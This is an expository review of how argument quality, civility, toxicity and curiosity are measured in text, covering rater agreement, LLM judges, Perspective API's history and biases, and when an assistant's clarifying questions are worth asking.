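An argument of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. The strengths are relative, so the best of ten bad arguments gets a high score. A developer deciding whether a reply is good enough to show users still needs an absolute standard.

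*A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) presents IBM's larger corpus, in which 30,497 arguments on 71 topics, each 35 to 210 characters long, are rated individually. Ten crowd workers answered the "as is" question about each argument. One version of the label is the share who said yes, with more weight given to workers who tended to agree with others. "Racial profiling unfairly targets minorities and the poor" got the top score of 1. An argument that student loans help people "reach excelent education" got 0.05, perhaps partly because of its spelling. The label therefore measures whether people would use the sentence in a speech, which depends on wording as well as reasoning and involves no fact-checking.

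Average kappa on this question was 0.12, compared with 0.83 when the same workers said which side an argument supported. Averaging over workers helps only somewhat. When Gretz and colleagues split the ten ratings of each argument into two groups of five, the groups' scores correlated at 0.42.

### Personal experience as evidence

A parent writes, "Twice this year a car has driven through the Mill Road crossing while my daughter and I were on it. Cut the limit to 20." This scores 1 on the DQI because the parent supports the demand only with an illustration. The Constructive Comments Corpus, by contrast, counts a personal story in a comment's favour.

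Under the taxonomy, the story's cogency depends on what it is meant to prove. It is relevant and, unless the parent seems to be lying, acceptable. Two near misses are enough to show that the crossing isn't always safe, but not that the same drivers would have stopped at 20. Raters will score sufficiency higher if they think the parent is making the first point rather than the second.

IBM's question puts such evidence at a disadvantage, because a friend couldn't truthfully use the parent's story "as is". Toledo and colleagues also told contributors to leave out information about identifiable people. A model trained on these labels would learn little about what makes a good personal story. But rewarding an AI assistant for telling personal stories would be worse, since it would have to make them up.

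### Why raters disagree about reasoning

Raters often agree less about reasoning than about politeness, even though logic sounds more objective. In the Commons debate on women's issues, the two DQI coders gave the same justification code to 41 of 56 speeches, the lowest raw agreement of any category. Kappa was 0.62, lower than for every category except respect toward counterarguments. Agreement on reasoning was also low in a 2025 study of online comments and a 2026 study of parliamentary speeches. In the taxonomy study, however, the logical dimensions had higher alphas than clarity or emotional appeal.

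Validity is the objective part of logic, but people rarely aim for it in everyday arguments. Most of these arguments are defeasible, meaning the premises support the conclusion but new information could overturn it. "There's a school, so slow the traffic down" is sensible until one learns that the school closed last year. Raters have no rule for deciding how much support is enough, so they have to use their own judgment.

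People also leave out premises they consider obvious, and logicians call the resulting argument an enthymeme. One rater may complete "There's a school on Mill Road" with "and children run into the street", and another with "and parents park badly", so the two score different arguments. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) treats such differences as information about how people can interpret a text. Raters usually don't have to fill in missing text to identify an insult.

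Raters' own beliefs also affect how they judge arguments. Someone who thinks that speed limits never change how people drive will find every argument for a lower limit insufficient, however well its author explains it. IBM told raters to disregard their opinions, but that means setting aside the knowledge they need to judge the premises.

### Is disagreement information or error?

Romberg and colleagues' recommendation to keep individual ratings is an argument for perspectivism, the view that several ratings of the same argument may be valid. In its weak form, according to *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), researchers consider different perspectives only when people label the data. In its strong form, the model's output also reflects them, for instance by predicting that most students will find an argument cogent and most experts won't.

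Romberg and colleagues compared three groups who had rated the same 304 texts from the taxonomy study, to show what averaging hides. Agreement on cogency, measured by alpha, was 0.37 among the three experts, 0.23 among students, 0.10 among crowd workers and 0.08 among all the raters together. They then simulated a model that had perfectly learned one group's average ratings. If it had learned the experts' ratings, it would still miss the students' average cogency rating by 0.70 points on the three-point scale. A developer who trains a judge on expert ratings may therefore find that it matches other people's ratings poorly.

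Experts don't necessarily agree either. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) applied the taxonomy's three branches to posts from question-and-answer, debate and review forums. Experts and crowd workers rated some of the same posts, and on those Romberg and colleagues found an alpha for cogency of 0.18 among the experts and 0.16 among the crowd workers.

The main objection to keeping every rating is that some disagreement is error. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites a finding that people who work with such data could not tell minority opinions from noise. Romberg and colleagues concede that they did not separate the two, but they point out that the experts who disagreed had developed the taxonomy themselves, which makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation. The high agreement on stance in IBM's corpus also suggests that the workers read carefully, though they may still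 have understood "as is" differently.

The objection is strongest for validity. If three raters in ten think that "all cats are mammals, so all mammals are cats" is a good inference, they are wrong, and a model shouldn't learn their view as one perspective among several. Persuasiveness, however, varies between audiences, and an average over all of them may not fit any of them. Sufficiency lies in between, since people can reasonably demand more or less evidence depending on what they stand to lose.

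Keeping individual ratings at least lets researchers investigate the question later, but only 24 of the 103 datasets that Romberg and colleagues found include them. Forty-five give no information about who the raters were. A developer who adopts perspectivism still has to decide how much each group's ratings count, because training needs a single reward for each reply.

### Language models as raters of arguments

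In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models rate 631 debate speeches, each of which 15 people had already rated. People and models used a scale from 1 to 5 to say whether the text was a good opening speech for its side. The best models agreed with people as much as two people usually agreed with each other, or slightly more.

Strong models ranked the speeches much as people did, but gave lower scores. Qwen-72B, for example, gave speeches by the 2019 model GPT-2 an average score of about 1.5, nearly two points below the human average. A developer who used such a judge to reject every text scoring below 3 would throw out many that people find acceptable. Using the judge to choose the better of two texts would be safer.

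*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* asked 12 open-weight models, since overtaken by newer ones, to choose the better of two arguments or call a tie. On logical quality, the best model made the same choice as a crowd worker 53% of the time. Always choosing the first argument would have matched 48% of the time, and random guessing 36%. The study also reports a kappa of 0.49, but its kappa for random guessing is 0.29 when it should be about zero, so the percentages are easier to interpret. Only one worker judged each pair, so we don't know how often a second worker would have agreed, and the highest achievable agreement may not be far above 53%.

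The same model also scored 53% on rhetorical and dialectical quality. It may have based all three ratings on one overall impression, or the crowd workers may have. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites evidence that LLM judges often confuse separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. A developer using an LLM judge to score logic should therefore test it on pairs in which the better-written argument has the worse logic.

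The wording of the prompt also matters. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) found that with plain instructions, models did best on short arguments, and their performance varied with where an argument came in the debate. Giving them worked examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced both effects.

Sternlicht and colleagues also asked five of the best LLM judges to rate new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five preferred them to speeches by expert human debaters. Models from other companies shared the preference, so it wasn't only a model favouring its own work. But no people rated the new speeches, so it's unclear whether they were better or just better suited to LLM judges.

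In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read 180 pairs of legal arguments by language models and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, and coin flips would have produced about 90 agreements. LLMs playing the judge consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither expert rated GPT-4o lowest. The LLM judges were evidently responding to something the experts didn't consider important, and a developer who used their judgments as a reward would be training for it.

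## Civility, incivility and toxicity

Raters find rudeness easier to recognize than good reasoning, but they also score other things as incivility. Politeness is a matter of manner, such as avoiding insults, swearing and shouting. Civility is respect for other people as participants in public discussion. Intolerance is denying some people equal standing, for instance by saying they should not vote. Toxicity is language likely to make someone leave the discussion. A comment can be polite but intolerant, or rude but tolerant, so a study's results depend heavily on which of these qualities it measures.

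### Rude speech and speech that harms democracy

*Democracy online* (Papacharissi, 2004) objects to equating civility with good manners, because democracy benefits from heated argument. It defines politeness as etiquette and civility as respect for the collective traditions of democracy. By these definitions, a driver who cuts someone off is rude but not uncivil, while someone who attacks a whole social group is uncivil.

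Two coders applied the distinction to 268 messages from political newsgroups, an early kind of online forum. They marked a message uncivil if its writer threatened democracy (for example by proposing to overthrow an elected government), assigned stereotypes to people, or threatened other people's rights. They marked it impolite if it contained features such as name-calling, vulgarity, sarcasm or a word for lying. They found 38 uncivil messages and 59 impolite ones, but only 17 were both. The stereotype criterion is broader than the definition, since it includes mild labels such as "liberal", which many people apply to themselves.

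In *Beyond Incivility*, Rossini (2022) makes a similar distinction in different terms. Her "incivility" is close to what Papacharissi calls impoliteness, a matter of tone that an editor could remove without changing the comment's meaning. Intolerance is a matter of substance and includes discrimination, threats of violence and denials of rights. One of her examples is the view that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote.

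Coders read 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news, from Facebook and news sites, and marked 37.8% as uncivil and 7.8% as intolerant. Only 10.8% of the uncivil comments were intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant ones were civil in tone. A filter that removed every uncivil comment would therefore have deleted more than a third of all comments and missed almost half of the intolerant ones.

Incivility was also associated with two things that deliberation researchers value, disagreement and giving reasons. The odds of incivility were about 1.3 times higher when commenters disagreed, and uncivil comments were more likely to give reasons for an opinion, though the coders didn't judge whether the reasons were good. Rossini found no significant relationship between intolerance and disagreement, which was a direct test of her argument that intolerance, unlike incivility, thrives where nobody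 objects to it.

### Respect in the Discourse Quality Index

The DQI leaves out politeness because, as Steenbergen and colleagues explain, institutions often prescribe polite forms, so using them is weak evidence of genuine respect. An MP who calls an opponent "the honourable gentleman" may only be following the rules of the House. Coders instead rate what speakers say about the groups a policy would help and about other people's demands, using the same scale for both.

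| Code | What the speaker says | Example about a group | Example about a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no respect | Only negative things | A Labour MP implied that Scots play the nationalist card to get more aid | A Conservative answered a call for women to run women's policy by asking about "man-free zones" |
| 1, implicit respect | Nothing explicitly positive or negative | Any neutral mention | Any neutral mention |
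| 2, explicit respect | At least one positive thing, whatever else | A Labour MP paid tribute to women's organisations | A Conservative called the government's approach "a positive step forward" |

The coders treated the sarcasm in the remark about man-free zones as disrespect, though a program that counts insults would miss it because the remark contains no rude words. They don't rate respect toward demands when the only demand on the agenda is one the speaker supports.

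The two kinds of respect don't necessarily go together. In the nine speeches from the Commons debate that could receive every respect code, speakers who showed more respect for the groups tended to show less for their opponents' proposals (a correlation of −0.83), though nine speeches are too few to generalize from.

### A courteous exclusion and an angry complaint

Suppose someone comments on a bill that would guarantee welfare recipients the right to vote: "I have great respect for people on welfare, and many of them work harder than I do. But nobody should vote on how much of other people's money they receive, so with regret I would suspend their vote while they receive welfare."

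A tenant writes to a housing association, and everything the tenant says is true: "You lying bastards have known about the mould since March, because your own inspector told you. My daughter has been in hospital twice. Fix it."

| Measure | Courteous exclusion | Angry complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Polite | Impolite |
| Papacharissi's civility test | Uncivil, because it threatens rights | Civil |
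| Rossini's categories | Civil in tone, intolerant | Uncivil in tone, not intolerant |
| Toxicity classifier | Probably a low score | Probably a high score |

DQI coders would give the first writer a 2 for respect toward groups because of the opening compliment. The comment meets the definition of toxicity if it makes welfare recipients leave the discussion, which it may well do, though other readers would stay. Classifiers mostly respond to the wording. *Reviewing the Performance of Automated Incivility Classifiers* (Bruns, 2024) reports that Rossini tested classifiers on tweets about immigration and found that profanity and insults got the highest toxicity scores, while discrimination and hostility did not score highly.

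The complaint also shows that tone can't always be removed without changing the content. Although "bastards" could be deleted with no loss of substance, "lying" is a true accusation. Both Papacharissi's and Rossini's codebooks count accusations of lying as rude, whether or not anyone lied.

A written rubric can catch politely worded calls to exclude people. In *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored politicians' tweets using a rubric that reserves its top score of 3 for hate speech, dehumanization and calls for exclusion or violence. But the same scale also covers mockery and insults, so a higher average could mean that politicians have become ruder or more intolerant. *Beyond Hate* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by labelling incivility and intolerance separately.

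### How Perspective API scored toxicity

Perspective API, the best-known toxicity classifier, comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructs how Jigsaw built Perspective API. At least ten crowd workers rated each training comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation it came from. Their instructions described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make someone leave or give up on sharing their perspective. Jigsaw merged the ratings into one label per comment and trained a neural network to predict the label from the comment's words.

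Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the instructions were looser than the definition. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions let workers call a comment toxic on either ground. The tenant's complaint would count as toxic even if nobody at the housing association stopped reading.

The link between toxicity and leaving is uncertain. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on them, though people may stay to watch a fight without wanting to join in. Toxic posts also don't reliably produce toxic replies. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (Seckin, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's classifier to study 1.4 million Reddit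 posts and found that a post's toxicity only weakly predicted the average toxicity of its replies (a correlation of 0.26).

Perspective's score runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to show how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic. It doesn't measure severity, so a comment that everyone finds slightly rude can score higher than a veiled threat that only its target understands.

The score is hard to interpret even as a probability, because Jigsaw scaled it to a sample in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 in that sample are toxic. In a forum where one comment in ten is toxic, harmless comments outnumber toxic ones nine to one. For every 70 toxic comments with that score, there would be 30 × 9 = 270 harmless ones, so only 21% (70 of 340) would be toxic. Yet researchers often used cut-offs such as 0.7 to sort comments into toxic and non-toxic, and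 many didn't report which cut-off they used.

### Why it became the standard

Perspective launched in 2017, when platforms were under pressure to deal with abuse and human moderators couldn't keep up. It was free, returned a numerical score for a text in about a tenth of a second, and eventually covered 18 languages. Google's name and Jigsaw's collaborations with Wikimedia and *The New York Times* also helped it gain users. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day.

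Once some researchers had used Perspective, others had reason to use it too, because their results would be comparable. Developers of language models adopted it through benchmarks such as RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether a model continues a text in toxic language. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion, and 29 to filter training data. Perspective outperformed academic hate-speech classifiers on realistic data but still performed poorly.

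### Identity terms and dialect

Early versions of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Words such as "gay" had appeared disproportionately often in abusive training comments, so the model learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity. Jigsaw disclosed the problem, listed 51 identity terms, and added Wikipedia articles containing such terms to the training data as examples of harmless text. Rieder and Skop report that this worked well for the chosen terms on Jigsaw's own tests, but the method still relies on people to choose the terms.

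The evidence on how far the bias extended is mixed. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) cites tests that found no systematic bias against particular groups, but also a study that found Perspective systematically over-flagged LGBTQIA+ communities.

Classifiers have also penalized African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the main evidence. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. That same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in every one.

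The bias came partly from the people who labelled the data. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in. In later work, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way.

The problem persists in classifiers still in use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert's average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for text in African American English as for text in Standard American English. The ratio would overstate the bias if the African American English sample contained more insults.

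### What language models have changed

Large language models can in principle consider who is speaking and why. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, are a good test of this because the same word can be an attack or a greeting. Perspective did badly on them. In one example from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a post about wanting lasting relationships used a reclaimed slur twice, and Perspective's identity-attack score was 0.72 higher than the share of community members who considered the post an identity attack.

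*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation models on the same 300 posts. The models' agreement with the majority of community annotators was low (kappa between −0.10 and 0.30). Agreement was lowest on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where nearly every model did worse than chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when their prompts included definitions. WildGuard, a model designed to screen conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

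Better instructions helped some models and hurt others. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at distinguishing the two. However, the larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests that it distinguished them to some extent.

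The test put the models at somewhat of a disadvantage. Annotators assumed that the writer belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. Three of the moderation models couldn't answer the question, so Chance and Chang counted those models' general warnings as answers of "derogatory". The models tested are also well behind current ones. Still, a developer can't assume that replacing an old classifier with an LLM judge removes the classifier's biases.

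### The end of the service

Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and says the company won't help users move to another one. Perspective's newer classifiers for curiosity and reasoning will also shut down.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should never have depended on a measurement tool they didn't control. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a changelog or letting researchers stay on one version, so the same text could get a different score a year later. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, 49% fewer prompts counted as toxic, and a benchmark ranking of 37 language models changed. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat these checks.

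Researchers also used the score to measure other constructs, including hate speech and political incivility. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its best possible F1 against human labels for incivility was 0.33.

Hartmann and colleagues consider Perspective's use in AI development especially harmful because it was circular. Developers removed text from their training data if Perspective flagged it, then used Perspective to grade the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly flagged African American English, the model was trained on less of the dialect, and the evaluation couldn't reveal the loss because it used the same faulty standard.

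Researchers have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that later classifiers can be compared against a fixed set of results. They want future tools that have fixed, citable versions, a clear statement of what is being measured, open training data and independent owners. They acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published more than its competitors did.

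Perspective's concept of toxicity will remain in use after Perspective itself is gone. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) uses Detoxify's toxicity score as a measure of civility and describes this as common practice.

### Why raters agree about civility

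In the Commons debate, kappa was highest for respect toward demands (0.84), well above the figure for justification. Insults and thanks need less interpretation than arguments, and the coding rules also make agreement easier. One rude word was enough for coders to classify a newsgroup message as impolite, and one kind word is enough for a 2 on the DQI, so coders don't have to weigh one statement against another. Steenbergen and colleagues considered a finer scale that balanced positive statements against negative ones, but found that its reliability could be a problem.

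Some of the apparent agreement between coders comes from the choice of statistic. Papacharissi reports a reliability of 0.91 for incivility, using an index that, like PABAK, doesn't adjust for how rare the label is. If both coders marked 14% of the messages as uncivil, kappa, which does adjust for this, would be about 0.65.

High agreement shows that raters share a sense of what is rude, but not that rude comments are disrespectful or harmful, or that other people would judge them the same way. Ten raters who don't know African American English may all find a friendly tweet offensive, and adding ten more like them would only make the label look more certain. A developer who chooses measures only for their reliability is likely to end up rewarding politeness.

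### Do civility norms favour the powerful?

Papacharissi discusses the philosopher Nancy Fraser's objection that Habermas's ideal of public debate described a realm for privileged men and left out women and people without property. Excluded groups form their own publics, and holding them to the dominant group's standards of politeness may suppress what is distinctive about how they talk. Rossini adds that people in power have called protests uncivil to discredit them. People who have been wronged also have more to be angry about, so a civility score penalises the tenant with the sick child for swearing but not the housing association that politely ignores the mould.

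Papacharissi replies that the problem is confusing politeness with civility. A norm that permits shouting but forbids attacks on people's rights would protect the groups Fraser is concerned about. Having no norm also harms them. The idea for Perspective came from a meeting with women whom the online harassment campaign Gamergate had tried to silence. Jigsaw cited a survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed.

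This is a good defence of civility as Papacharissi defines it, but a poor defence of toxicity scores, which penalize the tenant and may miss the commenter who would take away people's right to vote. Scoring substance instead of tone would be fairer to both, but raters would have to decide what counts as an attack on someone's rights, which is often what people are arguing about. Raters might agree on this less often than they do on swearing, although Papacharissi's two coders agreed about as often on incivility as on impoliteness.

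## Curiosity and the asking of questions

Conversational curiosity means trying to learn what another person thinks or knows. Most measures of it rely on questions, which are easy to find in a text. But people also ask questions to make a point, insult someone or fill a silence, and they can show curiosity without asking one, for example by saying "Tell me more about that."

Curiosity is also a personality trait, a lasting tendency to seek new knowledge. Psychologists usually measure it with questionnaires. The trait does not always match how a person behaves in conversation. For example, a very curious person may stay silent throughout a discussion, and a bored journalist may ask excellent questions because the job requires it.

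Intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong, is also different from curiosity. A doctor can be certain that a vaccine is safe and still want to know why a patient distrusts it. Someone who writes "I may be wrong, but I'd ban cars" shows some humility but no interest in anyone else's view.

### Six questions

Suppose a resident writes, "I used to oppose a lower speed limit on Mill Road, but after last month's near miss I want it cut to 20." The table lists six possible replies, and the last column shows whether DQI coders would score each one. They score a reply only if it contains a demand.

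| Reply | Type | Curious? | Scored by the DQI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you mean the whole road or just the part by the school?" | Clarifying | Yes | No |
| "What happened in the near miss?" | Follow-up | Yes | No |
| "Wouldn't a speed camera work better?" | Suggestion | Perhaps | Yes |
| "Who in their right mind wants to drive at 20?" | Rhetorical | No | Yes, as opposition to the lower limit |
| "Have you ever even driven a car?" | Hostile | Probably not | No |
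| "Anyway, any plans for the weekend?" | Keeps the chat going | Slightly, if at all | No |

A question's wording doesn't always show its type. The person who suggests a camera may want the resident's opinion or only want to promote cameras. The question about driving is an insult here, but a driving instructor could sincerely ask a new pupil much the same question. Raters can judge better if they see how the asker responds to the answer, which they can't see when they score comments one at a time.

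### Questions in the older coding schemes

The DQI scores two of the six replies, but none of the clearly curious ones. Steenbergen and colleagues leave out clarifying questions because their theory centres on demands, which concern what ought to be done, and a request for information doesn't propose anything.

Many of the speeches they coded are phrased as questions, but the coders scored the demand or argument inside them. The Conservative MP Cheryl Gillan asked whether a Labour member shared her hope that the government would keep supporting a programme called fair play for women. The coders read this as a demand for continued support and gave it a 0 for justification because Gillan gave no reason. When another Conservative, Robert Syms, asked whether women's position wasn't better than ever, they treated his question as a counterargument and judged how the other speaker responded to it.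 The index gives an MP no credit for sincerely asking an opponent to explain a worry.

Some later schemes do score questions. In a review of earlier measures, Lukito and colleagues list one for questions in general, one for genuine questions and one for inflammatory questions. A comment section full of hostile questions could therefore do well on the first and badly on the other two. A claim that people ask more questions on one forum than on another means little unless the researchers say which kind they counted.

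### Jigsaw's bridging attributes

In April 2024, Jigsaw added experimental "bridging attributes" to Perspective. These are qualities that might help people understand each other across divides. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists seven of them.

| Attribute | What the comment does | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Affinity | Mentions interests, motives or outlooks the writer shares with others | 0.86 |
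| Compassion | Shows concern or support for other people's feelings | 0.91 |
| Curiosity | Tries to clarify something or asks follow-up questions, to understand a person or idea better | 0.87 |
| Nuance | Brings in several points of view, or adds useful detail or context | 0.88 |
| Personal story | Uses a personal experience to support a statement | 0.95 |
| Reasoning | Makes specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect or provocation | 0.87 |
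| Respect | Shows appreciation or deference, or acknowledges another person's validity | 0.96 |

AUC measures how well a classifier separates two groups. An AUC of 0.87 means that, given a randomly chosen comment that raters labelled curious and another that they didn't, the classifier scores the curious one higher 87% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. Because AUC measures how well the classifier reproduces the raters' labels, its usefulness depends on how good those labels are.

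*Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) describes how Jigsaw trained an early version of its curiosity classifier. Three to ten crowd workers said whether each comment showed curiosity, and the classifier learned to predict the share who said yes. As with Perspective's toxicity score, a high score means that many readers would probably see curiosity in the comment, not that the writer was very curious.

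Ordinary crowd workers agreed little about curiosity. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock et al., 2024) reports an alpha of 0.193 for their curiosity labels, the lowest of the five attributes compared. The researchers then hired annotators for ten weeks, trained them in three 90-minute sessions, revised the definitions with them, and held weekly meetings to discuss difficult comments. On almost 12,000 news comments, alpha for curiosity rose to 0.625, the highest of the study's six attributes.

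That is a large gain, but alpha is still below the 0.67 customarily required for tentative conclusions. The gain also can't all be credited to the discussions, because the older labels came from a different labelling job and Schmer-Galunder and colleagues had used a model to select comments likely to show the attributes, which can change alpha. One annotator recalled that the group spent a lot of time debating how to interpret the definitions, so a new team working only from the written definition might not agree as closely. None of the annotators placed themselves at or to the right of the political centre, so the study can't show whether conservatives would consider the same questions sincere.

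Schmer-Galunder and colleagues warn that agreement gives no insight into whether a concept is valid. Jigsaw's definition and examples suggest that its concept is broader than conversational curiosity. The definition covers attempts to understand "another person or topic". In one example, the commenter asks whether France is sexist because Marine Le Pen lost an election, or whether she lost because France is sexist, and then whether her gender mattered at all. The commenter may be sincere or may be mocking the argument. In another, the commenter agrees completely with an article on climate change, then wonders, without addressing anyone in particular, how to persuade people to cut their emissions and how much wars add to the problem. When Saltz and colleagues showed readers comments that scored high on curiosity, one reader took them for "rhetorical questions that I wouldn't respond to".

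The classifier also can't tell whether a question follows up on anything. Hi-Network's *Google's Jigsaw subsidiary adds AI tools to build a nicer internet* (2024) quotes Jigsaw's documentation as saying that the attributes don't use context, so "What do you mean by that?" gets the same score after a confusing comment as after a clear one. Length may also affect the score. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, used Perspective's bridging attributes to rank comments about campus protests, and note that longer texts get higher scores from Perspective.

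Saltz and colleagues found that ranking comments by curiosity improved readers' impressions of one political comment section, but they didn't test whether the commenters wanted to learn anything. Stray and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on social media, but they averaged curiosity with five other attributes, so we can't tell from the results what curiosity contributed.

Curiosity therefore doesn't yet have a validated text measure. Trained raters can agree on it fairly well, and a classifier can imitate raters, but nobody has shown that high scores identify people who are trying to learn from each other. Once Jigsaw closes Perspective, researchers won't be able to test the classifier, but they can still test replacements on the comments Schmer-Galunder's team labelled, which are public.

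### Follow-up questions and liking

The best-known experiments on asking questions measured whether people liked the asker. In *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017) had pairs of strangers get to know each other in 15-minute online chats. They told some participants to ask at least nine questions and others to ask no more than four. People liked partners who asked many questions more than those who asked few, and rated them as more responsive, meaning better at listening, understanding and caring.

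Huang and colleagues found that follow-up questions mattered most. They distinguished these from other types, including questions that change the subject and "mirror" questions, which return a question the other person has just asked ("I'm from Leeds, and you?"). They trained a program to detect follow-up questions and used it to count them in transcripts of speed dates. People who asked more follow-up questions were more likely to get a second date.

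The speed-dating result gives the count of follow-up questions some criterion validity, because the count predicts a decision that someone made outside the text. But these data are observational. People may ask more follow-up questions because they are already interested or because the other person is saying interesting things. The chat experiment avoids this problem by assigning the number of questions at random.

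Random assignment also shows why liking is poor evidence of curiosity. Participants told to ask nine questions did so at least partly because of the instruction, and their partners liked them anyway. A salesperson could get the same benefit by asking questions without being interested in the answers. Liking doesn't show that the asker learned or remembered anything, or that the two people understood each other better.

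The setting also limits how far the result applies. Strangers getting acquainted have little to argue about and usually welcome questions about their lives, but someone defending an unpopular opinion may take five follow-up questions as a cross-examination. The experiments therefore don't show that asking more questions would improve a political comment section, where Jigsaw's attributes are meant to help.

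### Measuring intellectual humility in text

Researchers can look for intellectual humility in written phrases such as "correct me if I'm wrong", without knowing what the writer privately believes. Lukito and colleagues include this humility in "connective language", which expresses a willingness to talk with people who hold different views. Their codebook includes phrases such as "in my opinion" and "I never thought about it like that", and requests such as "Can you clarify". It excludes posts that contain hate speech, but doesn't exclude a post just for swearing.

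Four students practised over eight rounds of coding, meeting weekly, until their agreement reached an alpha of 0.73 on a sample of 1,000 posts. They then coded 14,107 posts from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook. The alpha is for connective language as a whole, so it doesn't show how well the students would have agreed on humility alone. Stopping the practice once agreement passed 0.7 may also have slightly inflated the figure.

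The larger problem is that people use many of these phrases out of habit. "In my opinion, nobody with a brain drives on Mill Road" contains one of the codebook's markers but shows no sign that the writer thinks they might be wrong. Under the codebook, a coder who found this comment disrespectful would exclude it, but "In my opinion, the limit should be 20" would probably count as connective, even from someone who would never reconsider. Lukito and colleagues also used 12 phrases, including "in my opinion" and "correct me if", to find posts for their dataset. Humble posts without these phrases are therefore likely to be scarce in it, and a classifier trained on it could learn to rely on the phrases.

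*The Computational Anatomy of Humility* (Guo, Potnis and colleagues, 2024) measures intellectual humility more directly. Its codebook, developed on 350 Reddit posts about religion, distinguishes signs of humility from signs of arrogance. The best model classified posts as humble, arrogant or neutral with an average F1 of 0.70, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.83 based on human annotators. Newer models may do better, but the posts cover only religious debate, and people may express doubt about their faith differently from doubt about practical matters such as speed limits.

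### Questions from an AI assistant

Human curiosity involves wanting to know something, and a reader can't tell from an AI assistant's reply whether the assistant wants anything. Developers can evaluate clarifying questions without resolving this, because they can measure whether a question serves its purpose. If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child, asking for the child's weight is useful whether or not the assistant is curious, because the right dose depends on it.

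Whether to ask depends on how likely the assistant is to guess wrong and how much a wrong guess would cost. If one question would settle what the user means, asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that an immediate answer would be wrong, *L* is the cost of a wrong answer and *c* is the cost of answering the question. Suppose a wrong answer wastes ten minutes and the question takes the user 20 seconds to answer. If the assistant would guess wrong one time in ten, guessing costs a minute on average, so it should ask. If it would guess wrong one time in a hundred, guessing costs only six seconds on average, and the question would waste more of the user's time than it saved.

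*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether models can identify the question they need to ask to solve a problem. Each logic, planning or school mathematics problem is missing one necessary fact, and the model must choose the question that would make it solvable from several options. Leading models of the time did well on the mathematics but chose correctly only 40–50% of the time on the logic and planning problems. They often chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve when given all the facts. Current models are much stronger, so the percentages are out of date, but the difference between solving a problem and knowing what to ask still matters for evaluation. Choosing from a list also doesn't show whether a model would write a good question itself.

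A clarifying question's usefulness is harder to judge than the need for it, because usefulness depends on what happens after the user answers. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2025) points out that people who label training data usually see only the conversation so far, so they may prefer a confident answer over a clarifying question. Its method simulates users' replies to a clarifying question and rates the question by whether the final answers fit what different users meant. This rewards a question for improving the answer rather than for sounding interested. Compared with standard methods, training on these ratings modestly improved the answers' F1, by about 5%, and accuracy in deciding whether to ask at all, by about 3%.

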